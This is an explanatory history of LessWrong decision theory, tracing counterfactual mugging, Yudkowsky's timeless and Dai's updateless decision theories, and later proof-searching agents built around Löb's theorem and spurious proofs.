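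Another reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose that the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A disposition to pay is then worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a disposition to refuse is worth 10,000p, so she should be disposed to pay only if p is below about 33%. Once Omega has appeared, she could stop worrying about No-mega, but she would then be using one observation, Omega's arrival, while ignoring another, the result of the toss. A reader argued that if she takes account of everything she has seen, she keeps her money, and if she takes account of none of it, she has to consider every predictor she might have met. Anyone who recommends paying therefore has to explain which probabilities the agent should use.

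Readers also looked for an everyday version. In one, a friend spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery while you are out. One of the two is worth $10,000, but he picks the other and asks you to repay him. Two readers thought you should pay, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Others noted that you will deal with this friend again and want him to keep doing you favours like this. Nesov had excluded such reasons from his problem, which may be why the debt to the friend seems more binding than Omega's request.

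The best argument for paying came later, when two LessWrong users altered the game. In their version, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who pays ends up with $9,900 either way, and one who cares only about the actual result ends up with nothing either way. So an agent can lose money by ignoring what she would have done if the coin had landed differently. The argument gives less support to paying in Nesov's original game, where an agent who pays on tails gets nothing back.

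### A theory that nobody could read

Yudkowsky thought that the agent should pay, but in July 2009, in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, he admitted that he had no general theory that gave this answer. He could easily explain informally why she should pay, but he had no formal way to make her decision depend on the probabilities she held before she learned the result. One reader replied that if he wanted help with his theory, he would have to publish what he had. A reader also asked Nesov for a mathematical formulation, and he answered that it was work in progress and that he would have written it up if he could state everything clearly.

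Dai opened *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in August 2009, by saying that there seemed to be "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he had tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. He credited Nesov with the idea of not updating on the coin toss, and claimed only to have understood it and made it easier to follow. Yudkowsky congratulated Dai on perhaps having solved one of the open problems.

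Dai also asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know. Dai said that mentioning it would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky quoted the question at the top of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* on 19 August, then listed starting ideas from which a reader with enough background could rebuild the theory.

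This did not satisfy everybody. One reader called the theory "vaporware", a word for software that a company announces but never releases. Yudkowsky replied that Dai and others had understood it, and that whatever he achieved, the same critics would find something else he had not done. Dai had a stronger objection. He said he knew enough about the theory to get research ideas from it, but not enough to look for flaws. If the theory was flawed, he argued, anyone who tried to rebuild it from the list would get stuck without knowing whether the mistake was his own or Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky answered that he had written out the central equation but had not finished formalising one part of it, and that he would not add Greek letters to make the work look more rigorous than it was.

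*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) finally gave readers a full account of the theory. It ran to 111 pages, and one reader complained that he had given up after about 25 and skipped to section 14 to find the decision procedure. Dai's alternative was already circulating by then. In a note added to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* in 2015, Yudkowsky wrote that Dai's theory "dominates both causal and timeless decision theory".

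## How do timeless and updateless decision theory work, and how were they developed?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) both treat the agent as a computation that may run in several places. Under both theories, the agent should choose the output that works out best given everywhere it will appear. Dai and Yudkowsky agreed on this, but in August 2009 they argued on LessWrong about how the agent should determine what depends on its output, and how much of what it has already observed it should take into account.

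### Dai's world programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August, Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can read its own source code, S, and takes an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. It must return a decision, Y, as its output. It can't find the right Y just by running S, because Dai wants to know what S should be.

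Suppose S is comparing Y with another output, Z. If it returns Y, every program that runs S on X will receive Y and continue from there. Programs that never run S may also depend on the choice. One might contain a routine that is written differently but always gives the same output as S, and another might contain a routine that returns only the first bit of S's output. Dai calls the effects on such programs "logical consequences".

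He brings in the physical world by treating it as one more program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI doesn't know which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might run. If what it wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, this amounts to a prior probability for each program and a utility for each way that program could run. The AI then decides in three steps:

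1. For each possible output Y, suppose that S returns Y on input X, and estimate how likely each combination of runs would then be.
2. Multiply each combination's probability by its utility, and add up the results.
3. Return the output with the highest total.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is one complete combination of runs, U(E) is its utility, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on X.

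The AI's decision depends mostly on M, which Dai had no method for calculating. Even an AI that could read the code of every program on its list would not have time to work out everything that follows from its choice. It would need to assign probabilities to facts that are already mathematically determined, such as the output of a long program it has not run. Uncertainty about such facts is called logical uncertainty, and Dai assumed that the AI has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to deal with it. He also left open how to translate a person's preferences about the world into preferences about programs.

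Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. He swaps the sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for $100 on heads and may pay $10,000 on tails. His program starts the AI's balance at $100. On heads, it runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If Omega predicts perfectly, the balances are:

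| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give $100" | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Anything else | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The AI pays, because $5,050 is more than $100. If Omega is fallible, the AI needs its mathematical intuition to estimate how much more likely Omega is to predict payment if S pays than if S doesn't. Paying costs $50 on average (0.5 × $100), and each percentage point of that difference adds the same amount to the expected payoff, so the AI pays as long as the difference is more than one point.

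An ordinary Bayesian agent that received the input "heads" would set the probability of tails to zero before choosing. Dai's AI instead keeps the tails run in the sum at its original weight of one half, which is why people came to call the theory updateless.

Dai used a second example to show that an agent that never updates can still learn from experience. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a score that is highest on average when the stated probability matches the true frequency. Counting each ball separately, the balls could come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. When the AI chooses what to say after seeing one red ball, it can ignore every order that begins with white, because its answer to this input doesn't affect those runs. The second ball is also red in four ninths of the remaining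 orders, so the AI says 4/9, as a Bayesian would. UDT and ordinary updating lead to different choices only when a run in which the agent never receives a given input still depends on what the agent would do if it received that input. Omega's prediction creates this dependence.

Yudkowsky noticed a stranger consequence of Dai's theory. Suppose that if a coin lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and a vast number of other copies wake up in green ones. You find yourself in a red room. If you think of yourself as a random pick from all the copies that exist, you should be almost certain the coin landed tails, since a random copy would hardly ever see red after heads. Under Dai's theory, you would bet as though the chance of tails were 50%, because each outcome contains exactly one copy that receives the input "red room". Yudkowsky found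 this hard to accept. But he thought he might have to accept Dai's theory by the same argument that had led him to TDT, since an agent who expects to meet counterfactual muggers would want to become one who behaves this way.

### Yudkowsky's calculators

Yudkowsky's reply, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, builds on causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl had developed into a general method for reasoning about cause and effect. A causal graph has a node for each uncertain fact and arrows from causes to their effects. Each node's value depends on its "parents" (the nodes that point to it) and on an independent random disturbance.

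TDT uses two rules about these graphs. The first is that learning the value of one node gives you no information about another if neither causes the other, you know the state of all their common causes, and you know nothing about their common effects. The second is a method for working out what would happen if a node had a different value. You cut the arrows that lead into the node, set it to the new value, and recalculate everything downstream, leaving everything upstream unchanged.

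Followers of CDT apply the second rule to the agent's physical act. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent cuts the arrow from the lesion to her smoking, finds that her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, and chooses to smoke. In Newcomb's problem, she cuts the link between her act and the earlier state of her mind that Omega examined. She therefore treats the million as equally likely to be there whether she takes one box or two, and takes both.

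To show that such a graph leaves something out, Yudkowsky imagines two calculators from the same factory on Earth. Somebody sets both to compute 123 × 456, then sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. You inspected both completely before they left, but you have not done the multiplication yourself. If you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too.

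Under the first rule, you should not be able to conclude this, because you have already observed the calculators' common cause, their physical state when they left the factory, and neither display affects the other. The rule holds for two sealed envelopes containing copies of the same letter. If you have not read the letter, opening the envelope on Mars lets you infer what is in the one on Venus. If you read the letter before it was copied, opening the envelope adds nothing. With the calculators, your uncertainty about the two displays is still correlated after you have observed their common physical cause. To keep the first rule, you have to add a node for the result of 123 × 456 and draw arrows from it to both displays. This node also behaves like an ordinary cause when the machinery is unreliable. If two calculators showed 56,088 and a third showed 56,086, you would suspect a fault in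 the third.

The agent's own decision is the output of a computation too, so it gets a node of its own. Under TDT, she intervenes on that node and leaves the arrow into her physical act alone. She chooses the act A that maximises

Σ U(O) × P(this computation outputs A □→ O | rest of universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, O. The symbol □→ means "if the first thing were true, the second would be true". The agent works this out by setting the node to A and recalculating everything downstream. "This computation" in the formula is the computation that evaluates the formula. Yudkowsky handles this self-reference with a diagonal construction, a technique from logic that lets a program contain a description of itself.

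In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the decision node to the agent's physical act and to Omega's prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. If she sets the node to "one box", Omega probably predicted that and filled the box, whereas if she sets it to "two boxes", the box is probably empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, she values one box at $990,000 and two boxes at $11,000, so she takes only the opaque box. A follower of EDT gets the same figures, but the two theories disagree about the smoking lesion. The lesion is upstream of the decision node, so cutting the arrows into the node leaves her chance of having the lesion unchanged, and she smokes. Yudkowsky adds that her liking for cigarettes is part of the starting state of her computation, which she already knows, so she has taken that evidence into account before she chooses. A reader objected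 that the lesion might only strengthen a desire that everyone has, so she could not tell from her own desire whether she had it. She would then be less sure about her health, but her chance of cancer would still be the same whichever output she set, so she would still smoke.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent knows by the time she reaches the city that the driver picked her up. She still has to recalculate his decision, because it depended on his prediction of hers and is therefore downstream of the decision node. As Yudkowsky describes her reasoning, if she had decided not to pay, the driver would have left her in the desert. She therefore pays, without needing to bind herself in advance.

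Yudkowsky claimed that TDT, with a correctly drawn graph, solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. But the theory doesn't say how to draw the graph, and he listed several cases he could not yet handle, such as computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly. Philosophers' puzzles usually state what affects what, but a machine would have to work this out for itself, and Yudkowsky thought that finding the causal structure of the world was as hard as building a complete AI.

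The calculator example also falls short of what TDT needs, because it shows only that a graph of someone's uncertainty should include a node for a result she has not worked out. TDT also requires the agent to suppose that the node has a value that may be mathematically impossible. One objection was that Yudkowsky had built one-boxing into the theory by assuming that a change to one instance of the computation changes all of them. He replied that if Omega's act and the agent's are correlated, neither causes the other, and the correlation remains after the agent has inspected her own code, then the graph must contain a common parent, and her decision is the obvious candidate. This argument supports the arrows in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't explain in general what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Researchers worked on this question about logical counterfactuals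 for years afterwards.

### Which facts should the agent hold fixed?

Drescher had been approaching the same question differently. He pointed out that an agent who draws every valid inference from a supposed action can reach absurd conclusions. Suppose action A7 is worth 7, action A6 is worth 6, and the agent knows she always picks the best action. After working out the value of A7, she considers A6 and reasons, "If I chose A6, it would have to be worth at least 7, because I always choose the best." The inference is valid, but its conclusion is false. By the same reasoning, someone who crosses roads only when it is safe could conclude that stepping into traffic would make the road safe.

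With metacircular decision theory, Drescher tried to let the agent decide which facts to leave out of such reasoning. The agent considers each set of facts she might leave out, works out which would lead her to act with the best results, and adopts it. She repeats this with the new set until her choice stops changing.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) objected that the agent in Drescher's proposal needs some decision theory to judge which set is most profitable, and that where the process stops could depend on the theory she starts with. If she starts with CDT, for instance, she could stop after adopting TDT for later predictions and keeping CDT for earlier ones, as a self-modifying follower of CDT would. He thought Drescher had described a test of reflective consistency but not yet a complete theory. Drescher agreed that his proposal was "too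 simpleminded to be correct" and called TDT the most promising decision theory he knew of.

Drescher had a reservation about how Yudkowsky described TDT. If the two played a prisoner's dilemma against each other, both might run roughly the same reasoning, and under TDT each would choose the output of that shared reasoning. But each player wants points for himself, while the shared reasoning favours neither, so Drescher did not want to identify himself with it. He preferred to start from a particular person in a particular place, who asks what else would be true if he cooperated. That person can conclude that if he cooperates, the other player does too, without first regarding the two of them as one agent. Drescher believed that this approach leads to the same choices as TDT.

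Under TDT, the agent avoids the mistake about A6 by cutting the decision node off from its parents, so she infers nothing about why she might have chosen A6. Dai doubted that she needed a causal graph for this. In his theory, the AI takes the program that describes its situation, replaces S with "return A6", and sees that the program yields 6. It never considers what its choice would reveal about its reasons.

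Yudkowsky replied that this only works if the AI can treat the rest of the universe as a program separate from itself. But a real computer's transistors exert a slight gravitational pull on everything around them, so the AI could not simulate the universe exactly without first knowing the results of its own calculation. It would have to reason approximately, and it would then need a rule for which inferences to draw. He gave the example of Lee Harvey Oswald shooting Kennedy. If you learn that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, you conclude that somebody else did. If you ask what would have happened had Oswald not shot him, you conclude that Kennedy would not have been shot. The first inference is evidential and the second is causal, and Yudkowsky thought that an agent needs the second kind when it considers its options.

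Dai described his formulation as "evidential". His AI supposes that S gives a certain output and works out how likely each outcome is on that assumption, just as a follower of EDT does when she conditions on her own act. But she conditions on a physical act after taking account of everything she has observed, whereas Dai's AI conditions on a fact about its program and starts from its prior. Yudkowsky wondered whether the causal and evidential versions might be equivalent for such an agent.

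After reading one of Pearl's papers, Dai said he understood the objection better but still did not accept all of it. He thought the AI should assume that A6 is the better action when it predicts what a very similar agent will do, because that agent would then choose A6 too. After making the prediction, the AI would drop the assumption and calculate the value of A6 separately. Whether this is safe depends on how the mathematical intuition works, which nobody had specified. Yudkowsky proposed splitting it into a part that draws a causal graph and a part that recalculates the graph for each output, but he admitted that the first part was "still magic".

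### Why a follower of TDT refuses the mugger

The words "rest of universe" in Yudkowsky's formula mean that the agent evaluates her options while holding fixed everything she knows, except what is downstream of her decision. When Omega asks her for $100, she knows that the coin went against her, and the coin toss is not downstream of her decision, so she holds it fixed. Paying is then worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so she refuses. Omega's prediction is downstream of her decision, but it only affects how much Omega would have paid if the coin had landed the other way, and she gives that outcome a probability of zero. She does pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem, because his response is downstream of her decision.

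Yudkowsky had admitted this gap in July in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can’t Solve*. Dai's theory closes it because the agent never discards the possibility that the coin landed the other way. In Yudkowsky's terms, an agent who follows UDT ignores every fact except which inputs her computation has received. She gives each possible universe a weight that she never changes, draws a causal graph for each, and intervenes on her decision in all of them together. The universes may include impossible ones that Omega is only imagining, such as one in which the third decimal digit of pi is 3 instead of 1.

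The July post also described limits of TDT that Dai's idea did not remove. TDT covers cases where the other party's behaviour depends only on what the agent chooses. For example, Omega fills the box if the agent will take one box, and the driver stops if she will pay. In a prisoner's dilemma between two clever players, each may want to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on his own. The first player's choice then depends on how the second player's choice depends on the first player's choice, and so on without end. Players in exactly the same position can avoid this regress by reasoning that they will do the same thing. Yudkowsky had no solution for players in different positions.

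The economist Robin Hanson had given him another problem. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then offer an eighth each to the four who got nothing, and keep a quarter each for themselves. All six members of the new majority gain, but somebody can break up that majority in the same way, and so on. A reader pointed out that game theorists already knew this as a game with an "empty core", meaning that no division is safe from every possible coalition. TDT did not offer a way to choose a division.

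### A game that a CDT program wins

Dai was not convinced that such agents would cooperate as readily as Yudkowsky expected. Soon after posting his theory, he imagined two people who each design an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's AI, with both source codes hidden. A designer who thinks the other's decision is independent of his own will want his AI to defect, even if he has to add a special exception to its decision theory.

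Yudkowsky answered that the designers' decisions are not independent, since both are trying to work out the smart thing to do in the same situation. An agent who follows TDT cooperates if her choice to do so makes the other player sufficiently more likely to cooperate, given the payoffs, so she doesn't cooperate with everyone who follows TDT. Dai replied with the example of a designer whose brain injury makes him build an AI that defects, but doesn't otherwise affect his skill. If everyone else's AI cooperates, he takes "everyone else's lunch money". Another reader thought the injured man was merely lucky, because anyone who decided to have such an injury would be making a decision that the others might also make.

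Dai sharpened the objection in the discussion of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In his new game, Omega has built AIs that follow TDT and cannot modify themselves. You submit an AI of your own, and Omega shows its source code to the others. The AIs then play a one-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing whom they face. Each of Omega's AIs has a 1/2 chance of meeting another TDT program and a 1/2 chance of meeting yours. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

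| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 / 5 | 0 / 6 |
| Defect | 6 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Suppose you submit a CDT program, which always defects. One of Omega's AIs reasons that if it cooperates, any other TDT program will cooperate too while yours defects, so it expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. It therefore cooperates, and your program defects against it and earns 6. If you submit a TDT program, everyone cooperates and your program earns 5.

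You do better by submitting the CDT program, whether you follow CDT or TDT yourself, because the other AIs read the code you submit and respond to it. If you followed TDT and had to play in person, but could rewrite yourself first, you would stop following TDT. TDT is therefore not reflectively consistent in this game, by the same test Yudkowsky had used against CDT.

Omega's AIs are easy to exploit because they cooperate even when most of the other players defect. If a TDT program has a probability f of meeting another one, its expected payoff is 5f if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates whenever f is above 20%. Hofstadter's superrational players would have had the same incentive to cooperate despite the defectors in their group.

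Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed reflective consistency only for problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, not on which algorithm she uses to decide it. Dai's game is outside this class because the opponents have read each program's code, so they reason differently about a program that follows CDT than about one that follows TDT. This restriction answers the charge that TDT fails by its own standard, but it also excludes many situations in which programs can inspect each other, which is where such a theory should be most useful.

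His other answer was that Omega's AIs might behave differently. They could defect whenever anyone submits a CDT program. A CDT program would then earn 1 and a TDT program would earn 5, so you would submit the TDT program. But if you submitted a CDT program anyway, each of Omega's AIs would get 1 by following this policy and could expect 2.5 by abandoning it. The result depends on whether you or the AIs settle on a policy first, even though you exchange no messages and chronological order may not matter. Yudkowsky called this the problem of "who acts first" and had no solution. He compared it to the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, unless the other driver has already done so.

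He also asked how Omega's AIs could have come to exist if submitting a CDT program is always sensible. If every designer follows Dai's advice, every AI defects and earns 1. A designer gains from the advice only if enough others ignore it, and so needs a reason to defect that the rest do not share.

The full paper, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), keeps the restriction on the kinds of problem. In it, Yudkowsky presents TDT as an extension of causal graphs that can represent computations, including the decision-maker. He claims that followers of CDT or EDT would choose to imitate a follower of TDT on "a large class of problems" if they could. This claim is compatible with Dai's game, where a follower of TDT would choose to be represented by a program that follows CDT.

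### Choosing a whole policy

Dai found a mistake in his own theory in February 2010. In the problem that exposed it, Omega copies you and gives the two copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing otherwise.

You are copy 1. Under the theory of August 2009, which Dai now called UDT1, you work out what follows if S returns A on the input "1", and then what follows if it returns B. To do this, you need to know what S would return on the input "2" in each case. Dai considered two possible answers:

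- If A on "1" implies A on "2", then by symmetry B on "1" implies B on "2". Both copies always choose the same letter, and you expect nothing whatever you do.
- If A on "1" implies B on "2", then by symmetry B on "1" implies A on "2". Both options look as if they are worth $10, so you might as well pick A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also picks A, and you both get nothing.

Dai had assumed that if S chose the best output for each input separately, the outputs would together make up the best overall plan. Here they did not. He fixed this by having the agent choose the whole plan first. Under the revised theory, UDT1.1, she sets her input aside, compares every possible policy, picks the best, and only then looks up what it tells her to do:

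| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | $0 |
| Second | B | B | $0 |
| Third | A | B | $10 |
| Fourth | B | A | $10 |

The two best policies are equally good, so she needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first one on the list. Both copies have the same code and therefore the same list, so both pick "A on 1, B on 2". Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10.

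In McAllister's notation, the agent now maximises

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy and M(f, E) is the probability of the combination of runs E if she follows f. The input X no longer appears. She could do the whole calculation before she receives any input at all, store the best policy, and never calculate an expected utility again. Hofstadter had wanted his players to treat the roll of a die in this way.

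This makes the calculation much larger. An agent with two possible outputs compares only two options under UDT1. Under UDT1.1, it compares 2 × 2 = 4 policies if there are two possible inputs, 1,024 if there are ten, and about 10^30 if there are a hundred. Dai's X was a string that held everything the AI had ever perceived, so no real machine could check every policy. UDT1.1 defines the best choice but leaves open how an agent with limited time could find it.

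Some readers did not think UDT1 was at fault. One argued that an agent could follow UDT1 and still win the $10 if she started with the mathematical intuition that copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. This is true, since Dai had placed no restriction on what the intuition could contain. Another reader called it cheating, because the designer would have solved the problem and hidden the answer in the one part of the theory that nobody could explain.

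UDT1.1 also relies on the copies having the same code. If Omega labelled two differently built agents with a spade and a club, neither could be sure that the other would list the policies in the same order, so they might break the tie differently. This made Dai doubt his earlier hope that agents with different goals could reach a good and fair outcome if each pursued its own preferences and considered how the others' decisions were connected with its own. Such reasoning had not been enough even for two copies of one agent who wanted the same thing. He now suspected that researchers would first have to specify a fair way to combine the agents' preferences, and then work out how to get each agent to join the arrangement.

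## How did agents that search for proofs turn these ideas into mathematics?

Dai's updateless theory of 2009 relied on a "mathematical intuition" that he had not specified. A year later Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote on LessWrong, replaced it in simple cases with an agent that searches for proofs. If the agent can prove that one output leads to a million dollars and another to a thousand, it does not have to guess. Members of the group could now prove theorems about what such an agent would do, but they also spent years on the problem of what "if" means when applied to an output the agent does not choose.

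### An agent that proves what it should do

*What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) starts with two deterministic programs, world() and agent(). To calculate a payoff, world() calls agent(), which returns a number that stands for an act. The agent can read the source code of both programs. Slepnev wanted a single agent program that would make world() return as much as possible in many different worlds, without its designer knowing those worlds in advance.

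Newcomb's problem fits into three lines. Returning 1 means taking only the opaque box, and returning 2 means taking both:

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return opaque + (1000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The second line is the predictor's work and the third is the agent's own choice. Slepnev's agent then does three things:

1. It searches through all proofs up to some fixed length for theorems of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u".
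2. It picks the theorem with the largest u.
3. It returns the a in that theorem.

Here the agent soon proves, from the code of world() alone, that returning 1 implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of 1,000. It therefore returns 1 and gets the million.

The agent is deterministic, so "agent() = 2" is false in the way that "7 is an even number" is false. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same problem for any agent that is part of its own environment. Such an agent will only ever take one action, so it is unclear what it means to call that action better than the others. In logic, "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. So returning 2 implies a payoff of 1,000, but it also implies a payoff of fifty million. Why doesn't the agent prove the second statement and take both boxes?

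Slepnev answers that the agent would then make the premise true by returning 2. Since world() would return 1,000, the agent would have proved a false theorem. This cannot happen if the agent's axioms are sound, meaning that everything provable from them is true. The agent acts on the theorem with the largest payoff, so it always receives the payoff stated in that theorem.

Vladimir Nesov, who had invented counterfactual mugging, extended the point to the acts that the agent rejects. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010), he supposes that the agent proves two different payoffs for returning 2, say 1,000 and 2,000. It could then derive a contradiction from returning 2, and from that contradiction prove anything, including that returning 2 yields fifty million. This is the earlier case that sound axioms exclude. So each act appears to have one consistent set of consequences, even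 though all but one of the acts are logically impossible. This is the sense of "could" in Slepnev's title, since his program can compare several things it could do even though it knows its own code completely.

A reader asked why the agent should use proofs when it could run world() with 1 in place of each call to agent(), then with 2, and compare the results. Slepnev conceded that proofs add little in a case this simple. They help when the copies of the agent in the world program are not marked. For example, the predictor might run a program that looks different from the agent but always returns the same number. An agent that can prove the two equivalent will take this into account without being told. In the same way, it will cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky's theory needed someone to draw the arrows from the decision to everything that depended on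 it, while this agent deduces them.

Slepnev called the method completely impractical, since searching through all proofs would take too long even for the three lines above. The method was also limited to what an agent "could" do itself, and he warned that an agent that reasoned this way about a different agent would "fail miserably".

### Five dollars or ten

The length limit on the search bothered him too. If it is too short, the agent misses the theorems it needs, and nothing in the code of world() determines how long is long enough. The obvious alternative is to stop as soon as the agent has one theorem for each act. But *A model of UDT without proof limits* (Slepnev, 2012) has a very easy problem in which that could go wrong:

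```
def world():
    return 5 if agent() == 1 else 10
```

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and no predictor is involved. It first finds a proof that taking the $5 gives $5, then a proof that taking the $10 gives nothing, so it stops searching and takes the $5. The second theorem says that if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing. This is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10, which makes the premise false. The axioms are still sound. People on LessWrong called such proofs "spurious".

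It is tempting to suppose that no such proof will ever turn up. For some agents one must, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let S be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, let ⊢ mean "proves", and let □P mean "S has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

If S ⊢ □P → P, then S ⊢ P.

In words, if S proves that P is true provided that P has a proof, then S proves P outright. One might expect a sensible system to trust its own proofs and so to prove □P → P for every P. Löb's theorem means that it can do this only for statements it can prove anyway. (If P is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, the theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.)

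Suppose an agent follows a rule that looks reasonable. It takes the $10 unless S proves the statement P, "taking the $5 gives $5, and taking the $10 gives $0".

1. Suppose S proves P. The agent then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
2. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true as well.
3. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. S can check this argument by reading the code, so S ⊢ □P → P.
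4. By Löb's theorem, S ⊢ P.

The agent takes the $5 because it has a proof that the $10 is worth nothing, and the proof works only because the agent takes the $5. This version assumes that the agent can always tell whether P has a proof, but an agent that merely searches long enough for one can make the same mistake.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the problem. One of Slepnev's readers imagined a world that pays 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2. A malicious version of Dai's mathematical intuition could be 99% confident that returning 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent would then return 2 and get 5. Both implications are true, the first only because the agent does not return 1, so a designer who checked them would find no error. The agent needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if its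 fixed computation had a different output, and "P implies Q" is too weak to supply one.

Slepnev's original agent, with its fixed limit, avoids the trap if the limit is generous. It keeps searching, finds the short proof that taking the $10 gives $10, and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. It is also unlikely to prove too early what it will do. To prove by general reasoning that it will take the $10, it would have to prove that its search won't find anything better, which would require proving that its own axioms are consistent. It could instead trace its own program step by step, but that proof would be too long for the search to reach.

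### Doing what you have proved you will not do

In April 2011, Nesov worked out a repair that did not depend on choosing the right limit. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take a particular action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Nesov stated the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", and Slepnev called it playing chicken with the universe.

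With this rule, an agent whose axioms are sound can no longer find the spurious proof that taking the $10 is worth nothing. If it did, it could combine that theorem with the easy proof that taking the $10 gives $10, and conclude that it will not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so its axioms would have proved a false theorem. The third step of the argument from Löb's theorem also fails, because a proof of P would now make P false.

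In December 2011, Slepnev published a full version in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011), crediting the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves that agent() ≠ a for some act a, return a.
2. For every act a, find a payoff u such that S proves "agent() = a implies world() = u". If some act has no such u, give up.
3. Return the act with the highest payoff.

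Slepnev proved that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. From the code of world(), S can prove that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking two pays 1,000. If S also proved a different payoff for either act, it would prove that the agent does not perform that act. The first step would then make the agent perform it, so S would be unsound. Assuming S is sound, the agent therefore finds only the correct payoffs. The same proof works for a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents with identical payoffs.

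A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell, for any ordinary program, whether it would ever stop. The agent applies it to a program that searches for a proof of some statement and stops if it finds one. The agent then learns whether the statement has a proof of any length, so it no longer needs an arbitrary limit on the search. Without the oracle, an agent that searched with no limit would never stop if there were no proof.

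The oracle also prevents S from proving what the agent will choose. If the agent were an ordinary program that halts, S could prove what it returns by tracing it step by step. The agent's first step would then be self-defeating, because S would eventually prove which acts the agent does not perform. To trace an agent with an oracle, S would have to prove that certain statements have no proof in S, which would amount to proving its own consistency. In Slepnev's words, determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach". He could also now define what it means for the agent to choose well, which is that the agent performs an act if S proves that act is best.

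No computer contains a halting oracle, but in March 2012 Slepnev showed how an ordinary program could do something similar. The agent searches until it has a theorem for every act, and notes the length L of the longest proof it used. It then searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for a proof that it will not perform some act, and performs that act if it finds one. In the $5 and $10 problem, a spurious proof of length L would lead to a proof, much shorter than 10^L, that the agent does not take the $10. The agent would then take the $10, so sound axioms cannot yield the spurious proof.

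In this version, the second search would miss the genuine proof if it were exponentially longer than a spurious one. Slepnev expected that somebody could build such a case, though he had not found one. Whether the agent chooses well can therefore depend on how the programmer wrote world(). Slepnev accepted this because two programs that return the same number are logically equivalent, and he did not want the agent to treat every such pair as the same decision problem.

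*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) writes an agent as a formula of arithmetic instead of a program, using a standard method for constructing self-referring sentences. If arithmetic can prove that the formula will "do" one thing, the formula "does" the other.

Some readers preferred to have the agent act at random on rare occasions, so that no act would be impossible. Slepnev replied that people on the mailing list had already discussed this, and that it works only if all copies of the agent make the same random choices. For example, an agent that plans to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem might take only the opaque box by accident while the predictor's copy sticks to the plan. The agent would then find the box empty and conclude that taking one box is worthless. Causal decision theorists arguably make the same mistake.

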